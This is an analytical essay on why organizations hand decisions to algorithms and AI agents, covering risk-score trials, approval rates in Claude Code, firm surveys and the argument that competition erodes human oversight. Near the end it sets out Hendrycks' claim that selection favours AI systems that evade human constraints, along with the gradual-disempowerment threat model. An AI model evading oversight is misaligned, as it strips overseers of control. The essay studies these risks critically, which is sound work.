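Child protection workers in a large Colorado county did better with an algorithm's help. Teams of about five met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial, run from November 2020 to March 2022, in which workers could see a risk score for randomly chosen families. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years.

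Among the 4,681 children in the trial, those whose families' scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), a modest average effect. The teams chose better which families to visit, and the county did not investigate more families overall. Grimon and Mills could not test the algorithm alone, but they estimate that teams using the algorithm did better than it would have done by itself.

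Several features of the process probably helped, though the trial did not test them separately. A team member read the new allegation aloud before anyone looked up the score. The algorithm did not use that allegation, so the workers had important information that it lacked. They also knew which facts the score reflected, could ignore it, and discussed each case until they agreed. Green mentions a similar technique in which individual reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

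The score was also advice, not a decision that would take effect unless someone objected. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, studied the same kind of advice in 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw risk scores alongside the usual records directed more services and foster care to the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. These trials suggest that algorithmic advice can help people make decisions, but they can't show that people would catch an algorithm's mistakes after handing decisions over to it.

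Even in this setting, people use scores selectively. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on a family's past. That may sometimes have been true, but it also gave them a convenient reason to dismiss scores they didn't like.

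Careful review of this kind takes many employees. If five people spent three minutes discussing each of the benefits agency's 10,000 daily applications, the agency would need 313 employees. If they discussed only the most uncertain fifth, it would need 63, as many as before it bought the software. The agency could then review the difficult cases much better, but it would save nothing on staff.

### Who takes the blame

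A reviewer with little authority may still get the blame when a decision goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents involving complex automated systems and the media coverage that followed. A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed for a failure despite having little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, as explained by EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography.

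Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers for misusing it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated more carefully, but they had no control over their superiors' decision to use a system that was almost always wrong.

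The four reviewers at the benefits agency could end up in the same position. One of them has accepted every decision, and a reviewer with ten seconds per case can do little to justify the public's confidence. The agency may keep them even if they catch almost no mistakes, because they cost little and it can tell the public that a person reviewed each case.

### Approving the work of AI agents

With AI agents, people can hand over authority a little at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally required users to approve each action by default, but they could let it act without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

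More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic interprets the increase as a shift from approving each step to watching for problems. This is plausible, but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 32% because users wanted to add technical context or corrections, so the interruption rate alone does not show how many serious mistakes users caught.

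The comparison may also exaggerate how much individual users changed. People who dislike supervising the agent or do not trust it may stop using it long before their 750th session. Those who remain could have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

Step-by-step approval becomes harder as tasks get longer. Among businesses and developers using Anthropic's models through its programming interface, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic also found that the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase did not jump when new models came out, so better models probably do not explain all of it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of the agent's permission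 requests, and the company made automated checking the default for many customers.

Office workers seem to check AI output a little more actively. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks. They used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, but only 6% with no changes. They substantially reworked or mostly redid 5%. These are respondents' own estimates, and light editing can mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it closely. Still, the 6% figure suggests that most workers look at the output long enough to change something.

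One in five workers told Epoch AI that AI now does all or nearly all of a task they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. In those cases, the organization may lose a second person who understood the work and could have noticed a mistake.

### Lost skills and the cost of going back

Reviewers may become worse at making decisions if they rarely make them. Green cites Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial automation for the finding that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause skills to deteriorate. New employees may be affected most. Someone who joins the benefits agency after it installs the software may never have decided an application from scratch and so may not know what a careful decision involves.

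Research on AI has not yet measured this loss of skill well. In 2026, the HBS AI Institute looked back at the recruiter experiment and asked whether a "perfect" AI partner slowly erodes the skills that oversight requires. The experiment could not test this because each recruiter worked for only about an hour. That is long enough to show a change in attention, but skills would take much longer to fade.

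Reviewers can lose information faster than they lose skill. The Colorado teams and the best bail judges were useful because they knew things the algorithm did not. If the benefits agency stops interviewing applicants or asking for payslips because the software does not need them, even an expert reviewer will see only the data the software used. Australia's Robodebt scheme had the same problem with its annual tax records.

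If the agency discovers that its software is unreliable and wants to return to human decisions, it has to hire 59 people. Assuming recruiting and training cost $10,000 per person, the total is $590,000, or about 23 cents per application over a year of 2.6 million applications, which many agencies could afford.

The delay is harder to manage. If training takes 60 working days, the four remaining employees can decide only 640 applications a day until it ends, and the other 9,360 that arrive each day go undecided. By the time the new staff are ready, the backlog exceeds 560,000 applications. The full staff of 63 can decide only 80 more applications a day than arrive, so they would need about 27 years to clear it. The agency must either hire far more people than it used to employ or keep using the software to decide applications while it trains the new staff.

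YouTube could bring people back within months in 2020 because it still had reviewers to call on, whereas Southwest had too few crew schedulers when its software failed. An organization that wants to be able to reverse a handover has to keep paying people it doesn't need on an ordinary day, and many organizations delegated decisions to avoid that expense.

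## Perceived competence or economic incentive: what the evidence shows

The cases so far support both explanations. YouTube gave its software more authority in 2020 even though it expected more mistakes, and UPS sped up the rollout of ORION when the tests went well. Counting cases would not show which explanation is right more often, because they are not a representative sample. Experiments and surveys cover many more people and firms, but most measure something slightly different from delegation by an organization.

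### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People often choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that predicts better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, participants watched an algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

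Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency and called it algorithm appreciation. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. They moved further toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect was weaker when the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own judgment, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than other people did.

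The two findings are compatible, because people may start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see one fail. A manager who has watched a program misjudge 50 cases may think less of it than a manager who has only read the vendor's brochure, even if the program made fewer mistakes than the staff did on the same set of cases. Careful testing could therefore make an organization less willing to delegate to a good algorithm, which complicates the competence explanation.

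Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found slight aversion to AI on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If one person rated an AI system and another rated a human doing the same job, the human would get the better rating about 56% of the time. Results differed greatly between settings. Another review, which MIT Sloan describes, covered more than 160 studies and found that people prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than a person at the task and that the task needs no personal treatment. If either condition fails, they prefer the person, as co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI*.

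*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) links such beliefs to delegation. Participants who thought an AI system was more accurate were much more likely to hand it decisions about grammar and travel. The link was weaker for questions about images, which most people delegated anyway. Perceived competence therefore predicts delegation by individuals, but an experiment would have to vary both perceived competence and price to show which predicts it better.

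### Price against accuracy

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch varied both perceived competence and economic incentive. They asked 3,971 Americans, recruited online, to imagine waiting for one of four decisions: on a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial, a disputed traffic fine or a coffee-shop gift card. Respondents were randomly assigned a person or an algorithm as the decision-maker, read descriptions of both, and could switch. In some versions, the terms were the same whoever decided. In others, the algorithm offered a better deal, such as a loan at 3% when the bank's employee would charge 5%. Respondents read a verbal description of each decision-maker's accuracy: "fairly accurate", "fairly inaccurate" or unknown.

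When the algorithm offered a better price, 61.6% chose it, compared with 42.7% when the terms were equal. In *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, a summary for the think tank Brookings, Bambauer and Risch report that 26% chose an algorithm they knew to be error-prone over a person of unknown accuracy when prices were equal, and 42% did when the algorithm was cheaper. The article it summarizes gives the first figure as 24%, which fits the article's other figures better. Bambauer and Risch conclude that price outweighed accuracy.

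Their own results don't support such a general claim. The table shows how much each change shifted the share of respondents who chose the algorithm, averaged over the other factors.

| Change | Share before | Share after | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm goes from inaccurate to accurate | 37.0% | 65.8% | 28.8 |
| Person goes from accurate to inaccurate | 41.1% | 66.8% | 25.7 |
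| Starting assignment goes from person to algorithm | 41.7% | 62.4% | 20.7 |
| Algorithm's price goes from equal to better | 42.7% | 61.6% | 18.9 |
| Algorithm's speed goes from equal to faster | 47.8% | 56.7% | 8.9 |

Price has a larger effect than accuracy only if the comparison starts from unknown accuracy. From that baseline, learning that the algorithm was accurate raised its share by 12.1 points, and learning that it was inaccurate lowered that share by 16.7 points. Both effects are smaller than the effect of price, but the 28.8-point difference between an inaccurate algorithm and an accurate one is much larger.

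Some respondents had to choose between a cheap, inaccurate algorithm and an expensive, accurate person. The lower price doubled the share who chose the algorithm, from 17% to 34%, but two-thirds still chose the person. Averaged over both price conditions, at least 74% chose the accurate decision-maker when the other was inaccurate.

Price and accuracy are hard to rank without a common unit. On the $20,000 loan in the scenario, the difference between 3% and 5% interest is about $400 in the first year, but nobody knows how many extra mistakes respondents pictured when they read "fairly inaccurate". A bigger discount would have made price look more important, and a description like "wrong half the time" would have made accuracy look more important. The choices were also hypothetical, and respondents earned 50 cents whatever they chose. In the traffic scenario, the driver had rolled through a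 stop sign, so a few respondents may have preferred an inaccurate judge.

The respondents who knew nothing about accuracy may be the most relevant to organizations, many of which have never measured their error rates. When the terms were equal, 65% of these respondents chose the person. The study's odds ratios imply that a better price alone would have raised the algorithm's share from 35% to about 58%. A fairly modest discount can therefore change which option most people choose when price is the only difference they can see.

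These respondents were all choosing who would make decisions about them, and they expected to receive the full discount and bear all the harm from any error. A bank that chooses software to assess loan applications saves money on each one but shares the harm from mistakes with the applicants, so it has less reason than the respondents to pay for accuracy.

### Why firms say they adopt AI

The US Census Bureau has asked firms why they use AI. Of roughly 141,000 American companies that used AI in 2016–18, 49.4% wanted to improve the quality or reliability of their processes, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Motivation for artificial intelligence technology adoption and utilization*. Another 37.1% cited upgrading outdated processes, and only 27.6% wanted to automate tasks that employees performed. Process quality was again the most common motive in 2020–22,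 at 45.8%, according to the bureau's *Census Bureau’s 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption*.

These answers are evidence against the idea that firms adopt AI mainly to replace paid staff. Firms probably didn't give them out of embarrassment about replacing people, since 50.8% of the firms that adopted robots in 2020–22 said they wanted to automate human labor. Most AI adopters also reported no overall change in their number of workers.

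These answers are weaker evidence that firms adopted AI because they thought it more competent than their staff. The answer choices for 2016–18 did not include lower costs or faster decisions, and companies could pick several reasons. A manager who wanted a more reliable process might have meant fewer wrong decisions, or fewer delays and less rework, which save money. Motives also differed widely by industry. Among firms that used AI, 69.4% of furniture makers cited automating labor, compared with only 18.1% of transportation and warehousing firms. In finance and insurance, 28.8% cited automating labor and 56.0% cited process quality.

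In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 American financial executives to rate possible motives for investing in AI from 0 (not important) to 4 (extremely important). Production efficiency averaged 2.9, labor productivity and better decision-making each averaged 2.7, and reducing labor costs averaged only 2.0.

The low rating for labor costs is weaker evidence against the cost explanation than it seems, because managers might describe some labor savings as higher productivity. Suppose software lets the clerks at the warranty company settle twice as many claims. The labor cost per claim falls from $5 to $2.50, whether the company lays off half the clerks or keeps them all and handles twice the claims. Its finance chief might describe the layoffs as lower labor costs and the growth as higher productivity.

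Executives whose firms had not invested in AI gave more informative answers. When asked why not, 42% said the technology was too immature, 33% were uncertain what it could do, and only 18% called it too expensive. This is fairly good evidence that a poor opinion of AI keeps firms from investing in it.

However, executives may believe AI has helped more than their results so far show. They estimated that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their own answers about revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the benefits probably take time to show up in revenue. Some executives may also have been too optimistic.

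### Comparing motives with outcomes

In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared firms' stated motives from 2016–18 with later data on production in each industry. If firms in an industry wanted AI to automate labor, labor should have contributed less to the industry's growth. There was no statistically significant decline, according to the trade publication TechInformed, although these industries did use more capital and buy fewer services. The clearest association was between firms wanting to expand their range of products and faster productivity growth in their industry.

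Firms seem to answer such surveys carefully. They predicted their use of AI six months ahead to within two percentage points on average, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. The outcome data covered whole industries, including firms that did not use AI, so early adopters could have achieved their goals without any visible effect in the data. The comparison is a reason not to infer results from motives, but it doesn't show that firms misreported their motives.

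Highfill and Samuels found in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* that greater use of AI was associated with lower prices, partly because labor and materials cost less. That fits the cost explanation, but firms can save money with a system they adopted for some other reason.

Most firms that use AI have not delegated much to it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from about 117,000 American businesses, around 10% of those the Census Bureau contacted. About 18% used AI, and 66% of those used it only to assist people with their tasks. Of the firms that had used AI to replace some tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. AI users' motives are therefore mostly motives for buying a tool, which could differ from motives for giving it authority.

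The results on jobs in Bonney and colleagues' *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* suggest the same thing. AI led to job cuts in only 2% of firms, but cuts were more common in firms that used AI in more parts of the business and invested more in putting it into operation. Once those differences were taken into account, employees' use of AI for their own tasks was not significantly linked to cuts. Firms that build AI into their operations are presumably more likely to let it decide things, and they may care more about labor costs than the average firm using AI. The survey can't confirm this because it did not measure who had authority over decisions.

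Large companies seem to be deliberately using AI without giving it authority to act. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a survey of 60 technology executives at American firms with revenue of at least $1 billion. Every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let AI agents look up information but not act on it. Yet the wholesalers used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey, more than the other firms did. The sample is small, and firms could be restricting agents because of legal risk or unfinished software as well as distrust. Still, if low prices were enough to make firms delegate, we would expect the wholesalers to have given their agents more authority.

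### Daily use with little trust

Programmers can rely heavily on AI without trusting it. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), only 6.6% of about 14,300 respondents trusted AI for many tasks, including important work decisions. Yet 73% of respondents who used coding assistants or agents did so every day, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

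The most popular answer to the question about trust, chosen by 48%, was that respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its output. This helps explain the difference. A programmer can often run a piece of code and see within a minute whether it works. If that check catches most of the mistakes, an assistant that is often wrong can still save an hour. Programmers who use AI daily in this way rely on it but delegate little to it, because they still decide what to keep.

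Programmers used AI much less where a mistake would reach customers immediately. About 67% used it to write code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. This pattern fits the competence explanation, since trust matters more when there is no time to check. The gap may also exist because many programmers never work on live systems, or because some employers forbid AI there. The published totals also don't show whether the programmers who distrusted AI were the ones who avoided using it on live systems.

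Trust in AI may have risen between 2025 and 2026, but Stack Overflow's surveys cannot show it because the questions differed. Stack Overflow says that the share of respondents with some trust in AI rose from 31% to more than 87%. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) notes that the 2025 question used a scale of trust in the accuracy of AI's output and included a neutral answer. The 2026 answers describe conditions for trusting AI, and the 87% includes people who trust it only for low-risk tasks.

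### Avoiding blame

Managers might also delegate a decision to an algorithm to avoid being held responsible for it. In that case, they might use an algorithm that is neither cheaper nor more accurate than the staff.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people delegate decisions to other people to shift responsibility. One participant could divide money equally among four people, take most of it for himself and a partner, or let the partner decide. A recipient could then pay to punish the others. When the partner made the selfish choice, recipients punished mainly the partner, although the participant who delegated gained just as much. Bartling and Fischbacher concluded that shifting responsibility is a powerful motive for delegating.

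An algorithm cannot be punished, so people affected by its decisions might blame the person who chose it. But delegating to software can make people more comfortable with conduct they would otherwise avoid. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025), participants could earn more by misreporting the roll of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves, while fewer than one in five were when they only set a general goal for a program that reported for them. Nobody threatened to punish them, so the experiments concern how people feel about their own conduct more than how they avoid other people's anger.

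The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Kentucky, where bail judges became more lenient once the legislature shared the blame, although the risk scores were no cheaper or more accurate than before. But the judges decided whether to follow a recommendation in a single case, which is a smaller step than handing over a whole class of decisions.

Blame can also discourage delegation. At the warranty company, clerks get 4% of claims wrong and the algorithm gets 10% wrong. A manager trying to minimize blame would choose the algorithm only if each of its errors brought less than 40% as much blame as a clerk's error. If people do lose patience with algorithms faster than with other people, many algorithms will fail this test. Avoiding blame therefore explains delegation best where someone with more authority has endorsed the algorithm, or where using it offers legal protection, as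 credit scorecards did for lenders.

### Delegation after proof

Breast cancer screening shows how organizations can gather evidence before delegating decisions to software. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for cancer risk. One radiologist examined scans with lower scores, and two examined those with the highest scores. The software therefore determined whether a second radiologist would examine a scan, but people still made every diagnosis.

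Radiologists using the software found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Interim results had already shown that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to the medical news site ecancer (2026).

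A health service that adopts the software because of this trial is acting as the competence explanation predicts. But it also saves a lot of scarce specialists' time, so its decision would not show which benefit mattered more. The trial's design reflects both aims. Its main purpose was to establish non-inferiority, meaning that cancers between screenings would not become more common by more than a set margin. A hospital needs to know this if it wants to save work but cannot accept worse results.

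By 2023, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, but only 61% of those had evaluated them for accuracy, according to research by Nong and colleagues cited in Brookings' *How are Americans using AI*. About a quarter of all hospitals were therefore using models whose accuracy they had not evaluated. These hospitals may still have cared about accuracy and relied on the vendor's tests, which can be a poor guide if a hospital's patients differ from those in the tests.

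### Why stated motives mislead

An executive who gives quality as the reason for adopting a system may be sincere, but surveys generally ask which benefits a firm wanted, not what would have changed its decision. If a firm installs software that saves $3 a case and makes fewer mistakes than the staff, its managers may be proud of the improvement in accuracy and mention it first. Cost still decided the matter if they would have turned down the same software without the saving, whereas accuracy did if they would have bought it anyway. The managers may not know which is true, because nobody offered them the software without the saving.

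Quality is also a more attractive reason to give in public than cost, particularly to employees who might lose their jobs. That may have influenced what Meta said when it replaced content reviewers with language models.

Firms' actions, like their stated reasons, don't clearly show whether cost or trust led them to adopt an algorithm, because cost and competence tend to change together. A new model is often both cheaper and more accurate than the one it replaces. Large firms can spread a system's fixed cost over more cases and test it on more past decisions. Cost pressure may even shape beliefs, since managers who badly need savings have a reason to look for evidence that an algorithm works and to accept weak evidence. A survey taken after adoption would then show high confidence in the algorithm, even though the need for savings came before that confidence.

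Perceived competence seems to matter most for whether an organization will consider an algorithm at all. Firms that think AI is immature mostly don't use it, and heavy users still withhold authority from agents. Once an algorithm seems good enough, cost appears to better predict when organizations delegate and how many decisions they hand over. This reading is tentative because the evidence about minimum competence comes largely from surveys, while the evidence about cost comes largely from individual cases. It also fits some organizations badly, especially those that bear the cost of errors themselves and keep paying for accuracy well above any minimum.

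### A test that would separate price from accuracy

A better study would vary an algorithm's price and accuracy independently. For example, an insurer with many branch offices could let each one decide how many claims to hand to the company's software. Head office would randomly choose half of the offices and charge them $2 more per claim than the others. In a separate random draw, it would give half of all the offices a version that gets 5% of claims wrong and the rest a version that gets 10% wrong. It would tell every office the price and tested error rate of its version, and both versions would be good enough for offices to seriously consider them.

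The two changes are chosen to save an office the same amount. If an average error does $200 of harm and the office bears a fifth of it, five fewer errors per hundred claims save the office $2 a claim. An office that only minimized its own costs would respond equally to both changes. If offices responded much more strongly to accuracy, perceived competence would matter beyond its financial value. If they responded to the price and largely ignored the error rate, cost pressure would be the better explanation. Bambauer and Risch's survey did not measure accuracy and price in a common unit.

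To measure real authority, the insurer would have to count the claims that the software settles without a serious check by a person, not the offices that install it. Head office could also test blame avoidance by promising some randomly chosen offices that it would take responsibility for the software's mistakes, while keeping the software's price and accuracy the same.

If half the offices would normally delegate most of their claims, the insurer would need about 770 offices, 385 at each price, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. The same offices can be used for the comparison of accuracy, because head office sets the two conditions independently. Few organizations have that many branches making separate decisions, but a software company with thousands of business customers could run a similar experiment on them.

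Knowingly giving some offices a worse algorithm would be hard to justify to their customers. The insurer could instead give every office the same software, test it, and share the real results with only half of them at first. An office that guessed an error rate of 15% and learned it was 10% would lower its estimate by five points while the software stayed the same. This would test perceived competence more directly than changing the software, provided the insurer recorded each office's guess beforehand.

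Ordinary events sometimes come close to separating the effect of cost from that of trust, as when YouTube lost reviewers in 2020. A rise in the wages of claims clerks or loan officers would be a cleaner test of cost. For trust, trials have measured whether credit scores or loan officers make better decisions, and researchers could check whether lenders that saw the results then handed more decisions to algorithms than similar lenders that did not.

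## What this means for the oversight of AI

Public distrust of AI may do little to keep humans making decisions if perceived competence mainly determines whether an organization will consider an algorithm, and cost determines how many decisions it hands over. Some researchers go further and argue that competition will lead organizations to give AI authority whether or not anyone trusts it.

### The argument from competition

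Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, tells an openly hypothetical story about companies that compete by handing decisions to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to governments and culture, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply it to armed forces as well. Taken together, their argument has six premises:

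1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more and more decisions.
2. Organizations that let AI decide gain an advantage over those that insist on human decisions or close oversight.
3. The others copy them or lose ground.
4. Organizations cut back oversight as their systems go longer without visible mistakes.
5. People lose the skills and alternatives they would need to take decisions back.
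6. Institutions that no longer need people's work stop serving people's interests.

AI is already cheaper and better than people at some decisions. In one experiment, car loans underwritten by an algorithm earned more and defaulted less often than those underwritten by people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with or outperform people across nearly all cognitive work. Recent progress has made this forecast more plausible.

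The best evidence that companies must follow a rival that delegates to algorithms first comes from stock trading, where the New York Stock Exchange lost most of the trading in its own shares to faster competitors. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose business in the same way, but they argue from AI's general advantages rather than from cases. Trading is an extreme example, because an order can go to another exchange in a fraction of a second. Few people change insurers to get a claim settled a day sooner. Welfare agencies have no competitors, and the officials behind Robodebt automated because they wanted savings.

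Hendrycks predicts that companies will check AI carefully at first, then drop the checks "in the name of efficiency" after months or years without needing to correct it. Something similar has happened with Claude Code. Its users approved almost every request, and Anthropic later made automated checking the default for many of them. But YouTube brought its human reviewers back in 2020 after seeing how many harmless videos its software had removed in their absence. Oversight probably lasts longer where mistakes are easy to see.

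The premise that organizations will be unable to take decisions back is less certain. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense cost. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, even before it can do them. Southwest's shortage of crew schedulers shows that an organization can lack the staff to make decisions by hand when its software fails. But one airline's failure is weak evidence about a whole economy, so this premise is mostly extrapolation.

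The last premise is the most speculative. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They point to states that live on oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but such states differ from others in many ways besides their revenue. Labor has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, so nobody has seen how governments and companies in a rich economy treat people when they hardly need their work.

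Hendrycks also argues from evolution that because AI systems vary, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others, selection will tend to favor systems that evade human constraints. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he compares IBM's chess program Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, with later systems that taught themselves and are much harder to understand. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but choosing a better way to build AI is different from removing the checks on its decisions. Organizations could also hand authority to AI even if the evolutionary argument were wrong.

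### Do high stakes slow delegation down?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had listed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this slow adoption to safety concerns, often backed by regulation.

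They also see races to cut corners on safety as an old problem with a known solution. Mining companies, meatpackers and steamboat operators once competed this way because other people paid for the accidents, and the races ended when regulation made companies bear the cost. Among self-driving car developers, Waymo had the best safety record and pulled ahead, Cruise lost its license and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

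The comparison covers only a handful of companies, and the threat of losing a license partly explains the result. Still, it supports the idea that firms take more care when they bear the consequences of their mistakes. Cars are also a favorable case, because investigators can usually trace a crash to the car that caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media turned out differently, partly because harms are so hard to trace back to a recommendation algorithm.

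Narayanan and Kapoor's list of 50 uses is weaker evidence against the competition argument than it seems, because it shows that organizations were slow to adopt complex models, not that they were slow to delegate decisions. A lender can use a simple scorecard to refuse a loan without anyone reviewing the application, and Robodebt's calculations needed little more than division. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to require that a system perform well on less critical tasks before they let it make consequential decisions. Australia's government did not do this with Robodebt, and Medicare's administrators did not insist on it for the WISeR pilot.

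The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, mostly without any formal decision by their hospitals, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures show how quickly people adopt AI on their own initiative, but not that they hand it authority, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for problems still chooses the treatment.

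Both sides could be right about different industries. Firms follow their most aggressive competitor when customers can leave quickly and the law lets rivals offer something cheaper or faster, as in stock trading after 2006. That competitor has much less influence where a regulator can take away its license. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. The competition argument is harder to rebut there, because no regulator can stop a rival army from delegating decisions to AI.

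### Why distrust is a weak brake

People who distrust an algorithm often have no say in whether an organization uses it. In December 2025, Utah began a pilot program in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Fortune (2026) reported that physician groups warned it could put patients at risk. State officials said it would reduce costs, prevent gaps in treatment and ease the burden on doctors, particularly in rural areas. Officials could take the warning seriously and still go ahead, because doubts about the AI's accuracy do not relieve a shortage of doctors.

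Managers may also delegate to a system they distrust. The warranty company that bears a fifth of the harm saves money by using an algorithm it knows is much less accurate than its clerks. Distrust is more likely to prevent delegation when the people who distrust the system make the decision and bear the harm from its mistakes. Many large American companies let AI agents look up information but not act on it, although legal risk may explain some of their caution.

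Greater accuracy gives organizations another reason to delegate. If the warranty algorithm improved until it got 3% of claims wrong, compared with the clerks' 4%, a company that pays for all the harm from errors would gain $6.95 per claim by using it, $4.95 from lower costs and $2 from fewer errors. Making the company fully liable strengthens the case for delegation once the algorithm is more accurate than the staff.

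This is the right result for someone worried about wrong decisions, but it does not address the concern of Kulveit and colleagues that people could lose influence even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Liability and accuracy tests are designed to prevent errors. A society that wanted people to keep certain decisions for other reasons would have to reserve those decisions for them by law and accept the cost.

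### What oversight can change

In the warranty example, the company delegates when its savings plus the sales it would otherwise lose to rivals exceed its share of the harm from extra errors, or c_H − c_A + k > s · L · (e_A − e_H). A rule that changes none of these terms is unlikely to affect that decision.

| Lever | What it changes | How an organization can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for errors | Raises s, the company's share of the harm | Blame a supplier, or count on victims not to sue |
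| Required human review | Raises c_A, the algorithm's cost; lowers e_A, its error rate, if reviewers catch mistakes | Have people approve cases without checking them |
| Right to contest a decision | Raises s; lowers L, the harm per error, if corrections come quickly | Make appeals slow or give vague reasons |
| Testing before deployment | Corrects the company's estimate of e_A | Test easy cases, or change the system afterward |
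| Audits, logs and incident reports | Show e_A in actual use; raise s by exposing errors | Choose a friendly auditor, or leave the logs unread |
| Limits on speed or scale | Cap the total harm from a fault; reduce the savings | Split the work among several systems or accounts |

Any of these rules also lowers k, the profit a careful company loses to cheaper rivals, if the rivals must follow it too. This is probably the best answer to the argument from competition, but it works less well across borders. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that limit AI to preserve human influence could fall behind economically. They regard most such limits as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it.

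### Liability

Suppose all of the warranty algorithm's extra errors are wrongful refusals, and the company has to compensate any wrongly refused customer who seeks compensation. If only one in five does, the company bears a fifth of the harm and still prefers the algorithm. Damages would have to be slightly more than twice the harm for it to keep its clerks. If keeping them also cost it $3 per warranty claim in sales lost to a cheaper rival, damages would have to exceed three times the harm. Damages could be lower if the rival had to pay them too, since its prices would rise.

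The history of industrial safety is fairly good evidence that liability and regulation work when harm is visible and easy to trace, but they do not guarantee that a company will prepare well. Knight Capital, for example, had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty program, even though it stood to lose its own money.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives a reason to expect more trouble of this kind with AI agents. An employee who might lose a career over a reckless act has a reason to hesitate. An AI system has no career to lose, so liability can affect what it does only through the organization that runs it. The organization has to respond to the threat of a lawsuit by restricting the system's permissions, setting up reviews and keeping records before anything goes wrong.

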